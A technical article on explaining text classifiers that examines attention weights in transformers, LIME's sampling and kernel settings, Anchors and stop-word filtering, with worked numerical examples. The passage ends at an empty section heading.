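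This argument is hard to rebut when the explanation is meant for developers, although Bastings and Filippova note that some of the alternatives have also produced unreliable results. They also mention work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained networks to put little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them. An auditor who checked only the attention weights would miss that reliance. The argument is less conclusive for other users. Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment in which attention trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster, which is closer to what a crisis responder needs.

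### Layers, heads and word pieces in transformers

Most of this debate concerned networks with a single attention layer. A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models, has attention in every layer and several attention heads per layer, each with its own weights. In each head, every token has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight that token s gives to token t is

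αₛₜ = exp(qₛ · kₜ / √m) / Σᵣ exp(qₛ · kᵣ / √m)

where m is the length of the key vectors. The head's output for token s is the average of the value vectors with these weights. A text of n tokens thus has n × n weights per head, and getting one score per word requires several choices.

BERT adds a special classification token, CLS, to the start of each text and predicts the label from that token's final vector. Researchers therefore usually keep only the weights that CLS gives to the other tokens. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so this still leaves 144 weights per token.

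Using only the last layer is common because its output goes directly to the classifier. But the previous 11 layers have already mixed each token's vector with those of other tokens, so a high weight on "waiter" may reflect information from elsewhere in the text. In the first layer, each vector still represents its own word, but many layers separate the attention weights from the predicted label. Neither layer's weights measure how much an original word influences the final output.

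Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers to estimate how information flows through them. If position 5 gives 0.5 of its attention to "not" in the first layer, and CLS gives 0.8 of its attention to position 5 in the second, this path from "not" to CLS has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Rollout adds up the weights of all such paths. It usually gives each token some extra weight on itself, to account for the connections that carry a token's vector past the attention step. But it leaves out what the value vectors contain and everything the network computes between attention steps.

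Attention heads often focus on different tokens, so the method of combining their weights can affect which words are selected. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes the two usual methods, taking the average or the maximum over heads. Suppose one of six heads gives "rude" a weight of 0.6 and the others give it 0, while all six give "waiter" 0.2. The average ranks "waiter" higher (0.2 against 0.1), while the maximum ranks "rude" higher (0.6 against 0.2).

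Transformers also split less common words into pieces, whose weights must be combined to rank whole words. Adding them is the natural choice, since attention weights are shares of a total. If the weights are 0.06 for "wait", 0.05 for "er" and 0.09 for "rude", adding gives "waiter" 0.11 and ranks it first. Averaging gives "waiter" 0.055 and ranks "rude" first. Adding favors words with many pieces, such as rare names, so it is worth checking whether they dominate the top of the list.

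Another correction multiplies each weight by the length of the token's value vector, because a token with a short value vector adds little to the output however much attention it gets. This partly solves the problem in the example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. However, length has no sign, and a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the label.

### The first token in decoder-only models

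Most large language models are decoder-only, meaning each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A classifier built on such a model usually predicts the label from the last token, so that token's attention weights replace those of the CLS token.

In these models, the first token often gets a very large share of the attention regardless of its meaning, a pattern known as an attention sink. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so the surplus goes to the first token, the only one that every token can attend to. The first token's value vector tends to be small, so this attention has little effect on the head's output.

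If every text starts with the same marker, that token can't explain why two texts got different labels, because it attends only to itself and so has the same vectors in every text. A list of important words should leave it out, but rescaling the remaining weights before or after averaging the heads can change the ranking. Suppose one head gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.08 to "waiter" and 0.02 to "rude", and a second head gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Averaging the heads and then dropping the first token puts "rude" ahead, with 0.26 against 0.24. Dropping the first token and rescaling each head before averaging puts "waiter" ahead, with 0.62 against 0.38. Averaging first is better because rescaling first makes both heads count equally, although the first head gave the two words only 0.10 of its attention.

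### Attention compared mathematically with gradients and LIME

Much of the earlier evidence came from experiments on particular networks, but Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for what different methods return when applied to the same classifier, a simplified transformer with one layer and several heads. With a single head, its output is the sum of αₜ (w · vₜ) over all tokens, where αₜ is the attention from CLS to token t, vₜ is that token's value vector, and w contains the final layer's weights. The classifier predicts the positive label when this output is positive.

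In the one-head case, the gradient for token t is

αₜ [ Wᵥᵀw + (1/√m) (w · vₜ − Σₛ αₛ w · vₛ) Wₖᵀq ]

where Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that turn embeddings into values and keys. The first part describes how a change in the token's value vector would affect the output. The second describes how a change in the token would alter the attention it gets, which matters more if its value differs from the average. Since αₜ multiplies both parts, gradients and attention are bound to agree to some extent in this network. But the gradient also includes w, so it can show that a token with a lot of attention had no effect on the output or a negative one.

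LIME, which replaces words with a placeholder and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, gives token t approximately

(3/2) (αₜ w · vₜ − α′ₜ w · v′ₜ)

where α′ₜ and v′ₜ are the attention and value for the placeholder in the same position. LIME's score is thus one and a half times the difference between the word's contribution and the placeholder's. For the two tokens that contribute 0.07 and 0.60, a placeholder contribution of 0.05 would give scores of 0.03 and 0.83. LIME would put them in the right order, and attention would not.

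In their example text, all the methods they compared gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative. Average attention and maximum attention both ranked "popular" highest, which no other method did.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights. Their formulas strongly support this for this network, although they also show that multiplying attention by w · vₜ would correct much of the fault. The LIME formula is an approximation for long texts and assumes that no word occurs twice, though it matched LIME's output fairly well on texts with repeated words. The more important limit is that the network has only one layer. With 12 layers, the value vectors no longer belong to single words, and there is no equally simple correction.

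### Combining attention with gradients or human labels

Recent work on full-sized transformers mostly treats attention as one part of an explanation. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply each attention weight in BERT by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, with negative gradients set to zero, and average the products over all layers and heads. The gradient estimates whether attention at that point affects the label, which the raw weight does not show. However, setting negative gradients to zero discards evidence against the label.

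On film reviews, the 20% of tokens with the most raw attention from CLS reproduced BERT's original labels with an F1 of 0.752. The F1 was 0.570 for random tokens, 0.812 for the gradient-weighted version and 0.859 for SHAP, a slower method that hides many combinations of words. Raw attention also fell between random choice and the gradient-weighted version on the other data sets, which fits Serrano and Smith's description of it as a noisy indicator. Eggen and colleagues present their scores as Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit. For the version that uses CLS, they point out that this only rescales the weighted attention values, so the improvement comes from the gradients.

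Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, uses a small neural network called ExpNet to choose the heads. For each token, ExpNet takes as input 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, 12 from CLS to the token and 12 from the token to CLS. Mihaila trained it to predict which tokens people would mark, using human rationales supplemented by ones that a language model wrote. The table shows F1 scores for agreement with human rationales on three tasks, each of which Mihaila left out of ExpNet's training.

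| Method | Sentiment | Grammaticality | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Rollout did worse than random choice on sentiment, so its more elaborate way of combining layers did not help it select the words people chose. ExpNet did best on all three tasks, but these scores measure plausibility, which ExpNet is trained to produce. This goes much further than tuning λ by human evaluation. Mihaila also trained ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly. If BERT relied on an irrelevant word such as "Posting" in a newsgroup header, ExpNet might well mark the words a person would have chosen and hide the fault.

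One of Mihaila's results shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. On hate speech, a version of ExpNet that used only the attention from each token to CLS scored 0.503, higher than the full version. In BERT's last layer, those weights affect only the tokens' own final vectors, but the classifier uses only the final vector for CLS. The weights that best matched human judgment on this task therefore had no effect on the prediction, although they may reflect information from earlier layers that did.

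## Selecting words with LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) deletes words from a text, runs the classifier on the shortened versions and fits a simple linear model, the surrogate, to the resulting probabilities. The words with the largest coefficients in the surrogate become the explanation. Because LIME needs only the classifier's probabilities, not access to its internals, it works for a logistic regression, a transformer or a service on another company's computers. Kshirsagar and colleagues also tried LIME on crisis posts. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, say that LIME remains popular because it works with any model and runs faster than exact SHAP, even though its results can change from run to run.

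### From random deletions to a ranked list

The text version of Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME software follows the steps below. The default settings come from the package's official documentation and a copy of its code on uithub.

1. List the distinct words in the text. The invented review "the food was not good and the waiter was rude" has ten tokens but only eight distinct words.
2. Draw a number between 1 and the number of distinct words, with equal chances. Choose that many distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each. Repeat until there are 5,000 texts, including the original.
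3. Run the classifier on each text and record the probability of the label.
4. Give each text a weight that falls with its distance from the original. If s of d distinct words are missing, the cosine distance is 1 − √(1 − s/d), and the weight is exp(−(100 × distance)² / (2 × 25²)). The number 25 is the kernel width.
5. Fit a weighted ridge regression, which is a linear regression with an L2 penalty. It predicts the recorded probability from the presence (1) or absence (0) of each word.
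6. Return the words whose coefficients are largest in absolute size, up to ten.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that the weight in step 4 depends only on the share of distinct words that are missing. The weight is 0.97 for a text missing an eighth of its distinct words, 0.50 for one missing half and 0.14 for one missing three quarters. "Local" in LIME therefore covers a fairly broad range of texts. For the invented review, texts missing just one word account for only 28% of the total weight.

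LIME's coefficients are differences in probability, so they are easier to read than log-odds. In an example from the software's blog post, a classifier gives a newsgroup message a probability of 0.57 for "atheism", and "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and it does.

The setting num_features determines k, the number of words to return, and affects how the software chooses them. For six words or fewer, the software starts with none and repeatedly adds the word that most improves the surrogate's fit. For more than six, it fits all the words at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. In both cases, it then fits the final regression to the chosen words alone. Asking for three words can therefore give a different result from asking for ten and reading the first three. In their paper,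 Ribeiro and colleagues instead chose the words with an L1 penalty.

By default, the software explains the second label in the classifier's list, whichever label the classifier predicted. If the order is "negative, positive", then "rude" will have a negative coefficient in the explanation of a negative review.

### A worked case: "not good"

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the phrase "not good" and its parts the probabilities below. Two words allow only four possible texts. The last column shows the surrogate's predictions if all four texts count equally and there is no penalty.

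| Text | Probability of "negative" | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| not | 0.6 | 0.775 |
| good | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.325 |

The coefficient is +0.45 for "not" and −0.05 for "good". Yet deleting "good" from the full phrase lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.6.

The coefficient of "good" is small because it averages two opposite effects. Adding "good" raises the probability by 0.3 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1, when "not" is absent. The average is (0.3 − 0.4)/2 = −0.05. The average for "not" is (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45. A linear surrogate has no term for the combination of the two words, so it misses each of the four probabilities by 0.175. It also wrongly predicts that "not" alone is more negative than "not good".

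The distance weights should help, since they are larger for texts closer to the original. They are 1 for the full phrase, 0.50 for each single word and 0.0003 for the empty text. If each text occurred once, the empty text would hardly matter and the surrogate could fit the other three almost exactly. Without the penalty, the coefficients would be +0.80 for "not" and +0.30 for "good", which match the effects of deleting each word from the phrase.

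However, the four texts do not occur equally often in a default run. Every random sample lacks at least one word, so the full phrase appears in only one of the 5,000 rows, while each word appears alone in about 1,250. The single-word rows fix the difference between the two coefficients at 0.5 (0.6 − 0.1), but not their overall level. The one full-phrase row has little influence on that level, which the ridge penalty pulls towards zero. The resulting coefficients are about +0.36 for "not" and −0.14 for "good", so the default settings give "good" the opposite sign from its effect in the phrase.

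Two-word texts are an extreme case, because no shortened version contains both words. In a longer text, many shortened versions still contain "not good". If a text has eight distinct words and the probability depends only on "not" and "good", in the same way as before, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows.

| Kernel width | "not" | "good" |
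|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.70 | +0.20 |
| 25 (default) | +0.56 | +0.06 |
| Unlimited (all texts count equally) | +0.44 | −0.06 |

At the default kernel width, samples containing "not" carry about two thirds of the total weight. The coefficient of "good" is therefore roughly ⅔ × 0.3 − ⅓ × 0.4, or 0.07. A narrower kernel gives more weight to texts that still contain "not", which moves the coefficient towards 0.3. Without distance weighting, the coefficient is negative.

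Mardaoui and Garreau found such a change of sign in a real text. LIME gave the word "came" a negative coefficient at a kernel width of about 10 and a positive one above 20, which is not far below the default. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. A sensible check is to run LIME at two or three widths and treat any word that changes sign as unexplained. For a suspected interaction, such as "not good", it is quicker to delete each word separately, then both, and compare the three resulting probabilities with the original.

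### What LIME returns for sums, trees and linear models

Mardaoui and Garreau analysed LIME mathematically to check whether its explanations make sense for models simple enough that the right answer is known. They proved that, as the number of samples grows, the coefficients settle at fixed values that depend on the model, the text and settings such as the kernel width. When the kernel is very wide, the value for a word is roughly proportional to the model's average output when that word is present minus the typical average when other words are present.

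If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs, apart from sampling noise. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. This additivity holds for the output that LIME receives, which is normally a probability rather than the log-odds. A word that strongly affects the log-odds may therefore get a small LIME coefficient in a text where the probability stays near 1 without it.

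For a model that returns 1 if a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word a coefficient of 0. A slightly larger decision tree returned 1 if a review contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". In 100 runs of LIME on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, these three words got clearly positive coefficients and the rest stayed near zero. "Food", which is enough on its own to make the tree return 1, had the highest coefficient.

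For a linear model with TF-IDF features, the LIME coefficient of a word is approximately

1.36 × (the model's weight for the word) × (the word's TF-IDF value)

If "rude" has a weight of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the score, and LIME returns about 0.82. LIME's value is larger because scikit-learn's usual scaling raises the values of the remaining words whenever LIME deletes some. The increase is by the same factor for every word, so the ranking does not change. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and a text in which no word has a dominant TF-IDF value, but the formula also matched LIME's output well at the default kernel width.

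These results are reassuring about LIME, but they are no reason to use it on a linear model, whose weights already give the exact contributions. They also cover only models without complicated interactions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

### LIME and Anchors on simple models

Like LIME, Anchors, the rule-based method that reported "not" and "bad" together, deletes words and queries the classifier. But it looks for the shortest set of words that is enough to keep the prediction the same in at least 95% of altered texts. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, tested both methods on models whose important words are known.

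One model classified a review as positive if it contained "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave its largest coefficient to "good" and smaller positive ones to "not" and "bad". Anchors returned only "good". Both results are correct, because LIME estimates how much each word contributes to the prediction, while Anchors looks for a set of words sufficient to produce it, and "good" was sufficient.

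Anchors can also leave out a word the model needs because that word is repeated, which is harder to defend. For a model that required both "very" and "good", Anchors usually reported both words in "Food is very very very very good!", but adding a fifth "very" could make it leave out "very". Anchors replaces each occurrence separately with a probability of one half. With four occurrences, at least one survives in 93.75% of altered texts, just under the 95% threshold. With five, the figure is 96.9%, so "good" alone meets the threshold. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so repetition does not affect its explanation for this model.

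Lopardo and Garreau then compared each method's words with the words that contributed most to a logistic regression. The table shows the overlap (the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either) and the average time per explanation.

| Reviews | LIME overlap | Anchors overlap | LIME time | Anchors time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.21 s | 0.19 s |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.45 s | 3.83 s |
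| IMDB films | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.73 s | 33.87 s |

LIME is better than Anchors for ranking words by their contribution to a linear model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors, which isn't designed to find the largest contributors. The comparison also leaves out models that rely on word order.

### Rankings that change between runs

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text and classifier can return different words. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method fairly robust to sampling noise because samples far from the original text get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees and warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting the surrogate model.

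The simplest check is to run LIME ten or twenty times with different random seeds and record each word's average coefficient, its spread and how often the word is in the top k. If "waiter" averages 0.031, "food" averages 0.027, and each varies by about 0.006 between runs, either may come third in a given run, so it is more accurate to report a tie. Setting random_state in the software makes every run identical. This helps with reproducing a result, but the words selected can still depend on which seed was chosen.

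Random variation falls roughly with the square root of the sample count, so going from 5,000 to 20,000 samples would halve the spread to about 0.003. Even then, "food" would rank above "waiter" in roughly one run in six, down from one in three, so separating the two words reliably would take many more samples. ELI5's TextExplainer tool has its own version of LIME, also with a default of 5,000 samples. According to its documentation, more samples take more time and memory but can give better results.

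Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem proves that LIME's coefficients converge, but it is of little help in choosing the number of samples. The sample count in the theorem includes the factor exp(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width divided by 100. At the default width, this factor alone exceeds 10⁶⁹. In their experiments, the coefficients settle with far fewer samples.

A stable coefficient can also be inaccurate. In the eight-word example, LIME with unlimited samples would still give "good" a coefficient of 0.06 at the default width, although deleting the word from the full text lowers the classifier's output by 0.3. A word list that is stable for one trained classifier may also change when the classifier is retrained.

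### Long texts

Long texts make the ranking less reliable for two reasons. Each word usually matters less, so smaller differences decide the order. Most of LIME's samples are also far from the original text, and a typical sample lacks about half the words. With 200 distinct words, only about 25 of the 5,000 samples lack exactly one word, so most words are never removed alone. In the theorem, the required number of samples grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling that number multiplies the required samples by 512.

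LIME's word selection may be unreliable if a long tail of words has nearly equal coefficients or if the list of selected words changes a lot between runs. One remedy is to find the few sentences that matter by deleting whole sentences, then run LIME on the words in those sentences while leaving the rest of the text in place.

### Broken sentences

Random deletion produces texts that nobody would write, and a classifier's output on them may have little to do with how it treats normal sentences. Tests that delete the selected words have the same problem. The blog post *LIME with code*, by aiden-jeon, shows shortened versions of a newsgroup message. In one, "Sorry, I accidently deleted my copy and forgot your name" becomes "Sorry, I accidently forgot". Another keeps only two of the message's 51 distinct words, along with punctuation marks. The classifier gives this version a probability of 0.90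 for "Christianity", compared with 0.72 for the complete message. This version doesn't distort the surrogate much because its weight is only 0.006, but a version without roughly half the words scored 0.83 and had a weight of 0.42.

One useful check is to read twenty of the shortened texts with their probabilities. If the classifier is very confident about fragments with no relevant content, the coefficients partly describe its reaction to damaged text. Another check is to compare deleting words with replacing them. The LIME package has a setting called bow, which its documentation recommends switching off for classifiers that use word order. With bow off, LIME replaces removed words with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" and scores each position separately, so the two occurrences of "was" get their own coefficients. For transformers, the explanation library ferret has a version of LIME that uses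 the model's own mask token by default. A model trained with masks is probably less disrupted by them, but words that rank highly under only one kind of removal are still doubtful choices.

### Classifiers that return only labels

LIME is designed for classifiers that return probabilities. It can still run on one that returns only 0 or 1, but the classifier's output then doesn't show changes too small to reverse the label. In the "not good" example, if only probabilities above 0.5 count as negative, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 become 1, 1, 0 and 0. With equal weights, "not" gets a coefficient of 1 and "good" gets 0.

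LIME can still work when the classifier returns only labels. It recovered nearly all the top words of Lopardo and Garreau's logistic regressions, which returned only labels, because heavy deletion reversed the label often enough. The method fails when reversals are rare. If all 5,000 texts get the same label, every coefficient is zero, and if only ten get a different label, the ranking depends on which words those ten lacked. Counting the reversals before reading the ranking requires no extra queries.

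### How well the surrogate fits

The software also reports R², the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate accounts for. A low value means separate word scores describe the classifier poorly near this text, and drawing more samples will not help. In the "not good" example with equal weights, R² is 0.63.

A high R² is weaker evidence, especially with few samples, because a regression with as many words as samples can fit almost anything. The demonstration by aiden-jeon reached an R² of 0.79 with ten words and ten samples, even though its code sorted the words by position instead of importance. Its explanation therefore consisted of the last ten distinct words in the message, including "your", "Sorry" and "forgot".

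A more direct check is to delete the listed words and run the classifier again. ELI5's tutorial *black box text classifiers* removes "kidney", "stones", "pain" and a few other highlighted words from a medical message. The classifier then gives "medicine" a probability of 0.376, lower than the 0.414 it gives "Christianity".

Even when LIME's coefficients are correct, the words in its plots can be unreadable. Zia and Malik found that default plots for LIME and SHAP garbled words in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew. Text-recognition software misread between 82% and 98% of the characters in the labels. A 2026 update to the plotting library Matplotlib fixed the default display for Arabic and Persian but broke a common workaround in all four languages.

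### Getting a probability from a large language model

A prompted large language model classifies a text by following an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word." LIME can explain the answer if it deletes words only from the review. However, LIME needs a numerical output, and the model returns a word.

Open-weight models and some commercial services give the probability of each possible next token. If the model gives 0.63 to "negative" and 0.07 to "positive", the probability of "negative" among the two labels is 0.63/0.70 = 0.90. Variants such as "Negative" should count towards the same label. This method takes one query per shortened text.

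Many models in 2025 and 2026 write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often determines the label before the model outputs it, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1 and does not measure how often the model would reach that answer from the same text. Turning the reasoning off gives a more useful probability, but it comes from what is in effect a different classifier.

Another option is to sample answers and count them. Asking 20 times about each of 5,000 texts would take 100,000 queries, and an estimate near 0.5 would still have a standard error of 0.11. Asking once about each text and using more texts is more efficient. The regression averages over the zeros and ones, so the coefficients have the same expected values as with exact probabilities, but more noise. This requires the model to sample answers in proportion to their probabilities, which usually means a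 temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the model gives its most likely answer almost every time, and the problem of hard labels returns.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This takes little compute, but models tend to give round values such as 0.9, which can hide the small changes that LIME needs. The stated number may also differ from how often the model would give the label.

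### The cost of thousands of queries

For small classifiers, the number of queries hardly matters. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. If each query to a large language model has 400 tokens, including the instruction, 5,000 queries take 2 million input tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million, that is $2 per text, or $20,000 for 10,000 texts. If the model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning per query at an assumed $5 per million, each explanation costs another $12.50.

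When a text is short, LIME can make fewer queries by storing the model's outputs and reusing them for duplicate samples. The invented review has eight distinct words and therefore only 2⁸ = 256 possible versions, so most of the 5,000 samples are duplicates and reuse cuts the number of queries by about 95%. This doesn't affect the result, provided the model always gives the same output for the same text.

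Longer texts can get the same benefit if LIME deletes groups of words. *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification*, a tutorial for the neural-network explanation library Captum, uses an image with four segments and tries all 16 combinations instead of sampling at random. Trying every combination of eight phrases in a review would take 256 queries, whatever the review's length. This removes the sampling noise and keeps "not good" together, but gives one score per phrase instead of per word. Captum also sends many altered inputs to the model at once, which saves time but doesn't change the number of predictions.

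Deleting one word at a time takes even fewer queries, nine for the invented review and 201 for a text with 200 distinct words. In the "not good" example, it gives the exact effects, 0.8 and 0.3, which LIME only approximates. But it can miss the influence of redundant words. If a review contains both "rude" and "awful", and either is enough for a negative label, deleting one at a time may make both seem unimportant. LIME often deletes both together, so it can detect their influence. When a language model can be queried only a few times, single deletions are a good start, followed by LIME if no deletion has much effect.

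A more ambitious approach is to train a small network to predict LIME's scores. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, in *PFLex* (2025), did this for two BERT classifiers, one for emotions and one for signs of depression. For a 30-word sentence, LIME took 40.77 seconds and PFLex took 0.55. Their figures show that PFLex reduces computation by a factor of about 4,100 for long sentences and 256 for short ones, less than the four orders of magnitude they claim.

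PFLex agrees with LIME mainly on the most important words. Their scores were about 60% similar across all words and over 90% similar for the top tenth. Removing the word LIME ranked highest lowered the emotion classifier's accuracy from 93% to 20%, while removing PFLex's top word lowered it to 34%, so PFLex, though faster, is somewhat worse at finding the decisive word.

Rahulamathavan and colleagues also needed LIME scores for about 1,000 training sentences per label, so their method saves computation only after thousands of ordinary LIME runs, and the network can learn LIME's mistakes. PFLex uses the vectors inside BERT, including the one for the CLS token. Commercial language models that return only text don't provide these vectors, so the practical ways to reduce computation for them are still to use fewer samples, use larger units of text, or delete one unit at a time.

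## Keeping only content words

Lists of important words often contain "the", "and" or a comma, which give a reader very little information. Keeping only content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs) makes the list easier to read, but it may remove a function word that the classifier relied on, such as "not".

Kshirsagar and colleagues call content words "desirable compared to stop words or punctuation" as seeds for explaining crisis posts. This preference is reasonable, but they don't describe a content-word filter for any of their three selection methods or report a comparison with and without one.

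### Stop lists, part-of-speech filters and punctuation filters

A stop list is a fixed list of frequent words, mostly function words, that a program discards regardless of context. If the list contains "will", the program drops the word from both "she will call" and "she changed her will".

A part-of-speech filter tags each word in its sentence and keeps only certain classes, so it can keep a word in one use and drop it in another. The results depend on the tag set. In the Penn Treebank tags, an older standard for English, "not" is an adverb and "was" is a verb, so a filter that keeps verbs and adverbs keeps both. In Universal Dependencies, a newer standard for many languages, "not" is a particle and the "was" in "was rude" is an auxiliary, so the same filter drops both.

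A punctuation filter is often harmless, but it can remove evidence of sentiment, such as an exclamation mark or a sad face typed as ":(". *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) shows the top words from five explanation methods for a film review that a classifier wrongly labelled negative. Three of the five methods listed a question mark.

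Stop lists vary more than their users may expect. *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) compares 52 English lists and reports odd gaps, such as a list with "hasn't" but not "hadn't", and odd entries, such as "computer". The table compares the English lists in scikit-learn and NLTK, a Python library for language processing.

| Words | On the NLTK list | On the scikit-learn list |
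|---|---|---|
| not, no | yes | yes |
| me, my, myself | yes | yes |
| than | yes | yes |
| never, always, nothing | no | yes |
| must | no | yes |
| alone, cry, empty | no | yes |
| shall | no | no |

The scikit-learn stop word list would be a poor choice for crisis posts because it includes "alone" and "empty", which may be the words a responder needs to see. *Chapter 3 Stop words*, from a textbook on text analysis, warns that ready-made lists differ in quality and that a list for a particular subject will probably have to be built by hand.

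A stop list can also fail to match the tokenizer, as Nothman and colleagues point out. If the list contains "don't" but the tokenizer splits it into "do" and "n't", the list may not remove the negation. scikit-learn's default tokenizer turns "don't" into "don" and discards all one-letter words, so "I" disappears even without a stop list.

### Where to apply the filter

A program can filter words before training, before LIME's deletions, after ranking, or only when displaying the results. Of these, only filtering before training changes the model.

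If stop words are removed before training and the stop list contains "not", the invented review "the food was not good and the waiter was rude" becomes "food good waiter rude". With the logistic-regression weights from the earlier example, the probability of "negative" would fall from 0.80 to 0.60. Retraining would also change the weights. Complaints that contained "not good" would now contain "good" without "not", so "good" would become weaker evidence of praise. The coefficients would correctly describe this new classifier, but not one that reads the full text.

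The filter can be applied before LIME's deletions, so that every function word stays in place and only content words are deleted. The invented review has four distinct content words, so there are 16 possible versions instead of 256. The filter also changes the scores. In the eight-word example from the section on LIME, "good" had a coefficient of only 0.06 at the default settings, although deleting it from the full text lowered the probability of "negative" by 0.30. If "not" stays in every version, the coefficient rises to 0.30. That is a better estimate, but the reader then sees "good" as evidence for a negative label without the "not" that explains why.

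Filtering after ranking doesn't change the scores, but the words selected can depend on whether the program filters before or after it cuts the list to k words. The table shows the results for the invented review with k = 3, using the signed logistic-regression ranking.

| Filter | Words selected | Probability of "negative" after deleting them |
|---|---|---|
| None | rude, not, waiter | 0.13 |
| Stop list after the cut | rude, waiter | 0.27 |
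| Stop list before the cut | rude, waiter, food | 0.25 |

Filtering for content words after selecting the top k leaves fewer than k words, while filtering first fills the gap with a weaker word, here "food", whose weight is only 0.1. The filled list looks complete, so readers cannot tell that a much stronger word is missing. To get k content words from LIME, one has to request more than k and then filter them, and the number requested can itself affect the scores.

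The program can keep the full ranking and hide function words, or show them in grey, only when it displays the results. This is usually the safest choice because anyone who doubts the short list can look at the full one.

### The case for filtering

Vo and colleagues treat function words as a fault in an explanation. Their "purity" measure is the percentage of selected words that are punctuation marks or on NLTK's stop-word list, so lower is better. LIME's top ten words scored 36.55% on film reviews, 37.73% on posts that might contain hate speech and 29.15% on news articles. Their own method, AIM, which trains a neural network to produce explanations, scored 8.22%, 19.78% and 3.83%.

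Having so few function words did not seem to make AIM's lists worse. When the classifier received only AIM's ten words from a film review, it gave the same label as for the full review 99.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% for LIME's words. Content words may therefore be enough to classify sentiment in most film reviews.

Vo and colleagues also asked 30 students to judge the sentiment of 50 film reviews from ten selected words per review. The accuracy figures leave out reviews that a student could not decide on.

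| Method | Stop words and punctuation | Accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 8.2% | 90.1% | 8.4% |
| L2X | 12.9% | 83.0% | 12.2% |
| LIME | 36.6% | 84.1% | 19.2% |

Students were undecided less often when the lists had fewer function words. But their judgments were slightly less accurate with L2X, another method that trains a network to select words, than with LIME, even though L2X's lists had far fewer function words. The three methods also differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of filtering out function words.

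A more basic problem with purity as a measure of quality is that anyone can get a perfect score of 0% by removing NLTK stop words from a list, whatever words remain. Purity measures one aspect of plausibility but not faithfulness.

The case for filtering is stronger when the list describes a whole data set. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, ran Anchors on thousands of short texts to find the 20 words that mattered most overall. In their version, a word is an anchor if the prediction usually stays the same when that word is kept and other words change. "The" occurs so often that it gets a high total even if it is wrongly identified as an anchor in only a small share of cases.

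Mor and colleagues removed stop words and words that occurred fewer than five times, and reported that this made computation much faster, with a "negligible loss of quality". They measured quality by deleting the top words from the texts and averaging the fall in the label's probability.

This result is weak evidence that function words don't matter. It covers both filters together, and an average over many texts can hide a large loss in a few. Their own word lists are another reason for caution. For toy reviews classified as genuine rather than spam, the top two words without the filter were "not" and "but". With the filter, both disappeared and the list began with "small", "broke" and "disappointed".

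Mor and colleagues also propose a score that pushes down "the" without a stop list. With their settings, and before a smoothing step that leaves the order unchanged, it is

score = 2 × (the word's share of all anchors) − (the word's share of all non-anchors)

Suppose "the" makes up 4% of anchors and 6% of the remaining words, while "not" makes up 3% of anchors and 1% of the remaining words. Counting anchors alone would rank "the" above "not", but the score reverses that order, with 0.05 for "not" and 0.02 for "the". In the toy reviews, counting put "the", "to", "this" and "was" in the top ten. The new score removed all four but kept "not" and "but", a better result than a stop list would give.

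### Function words that matter

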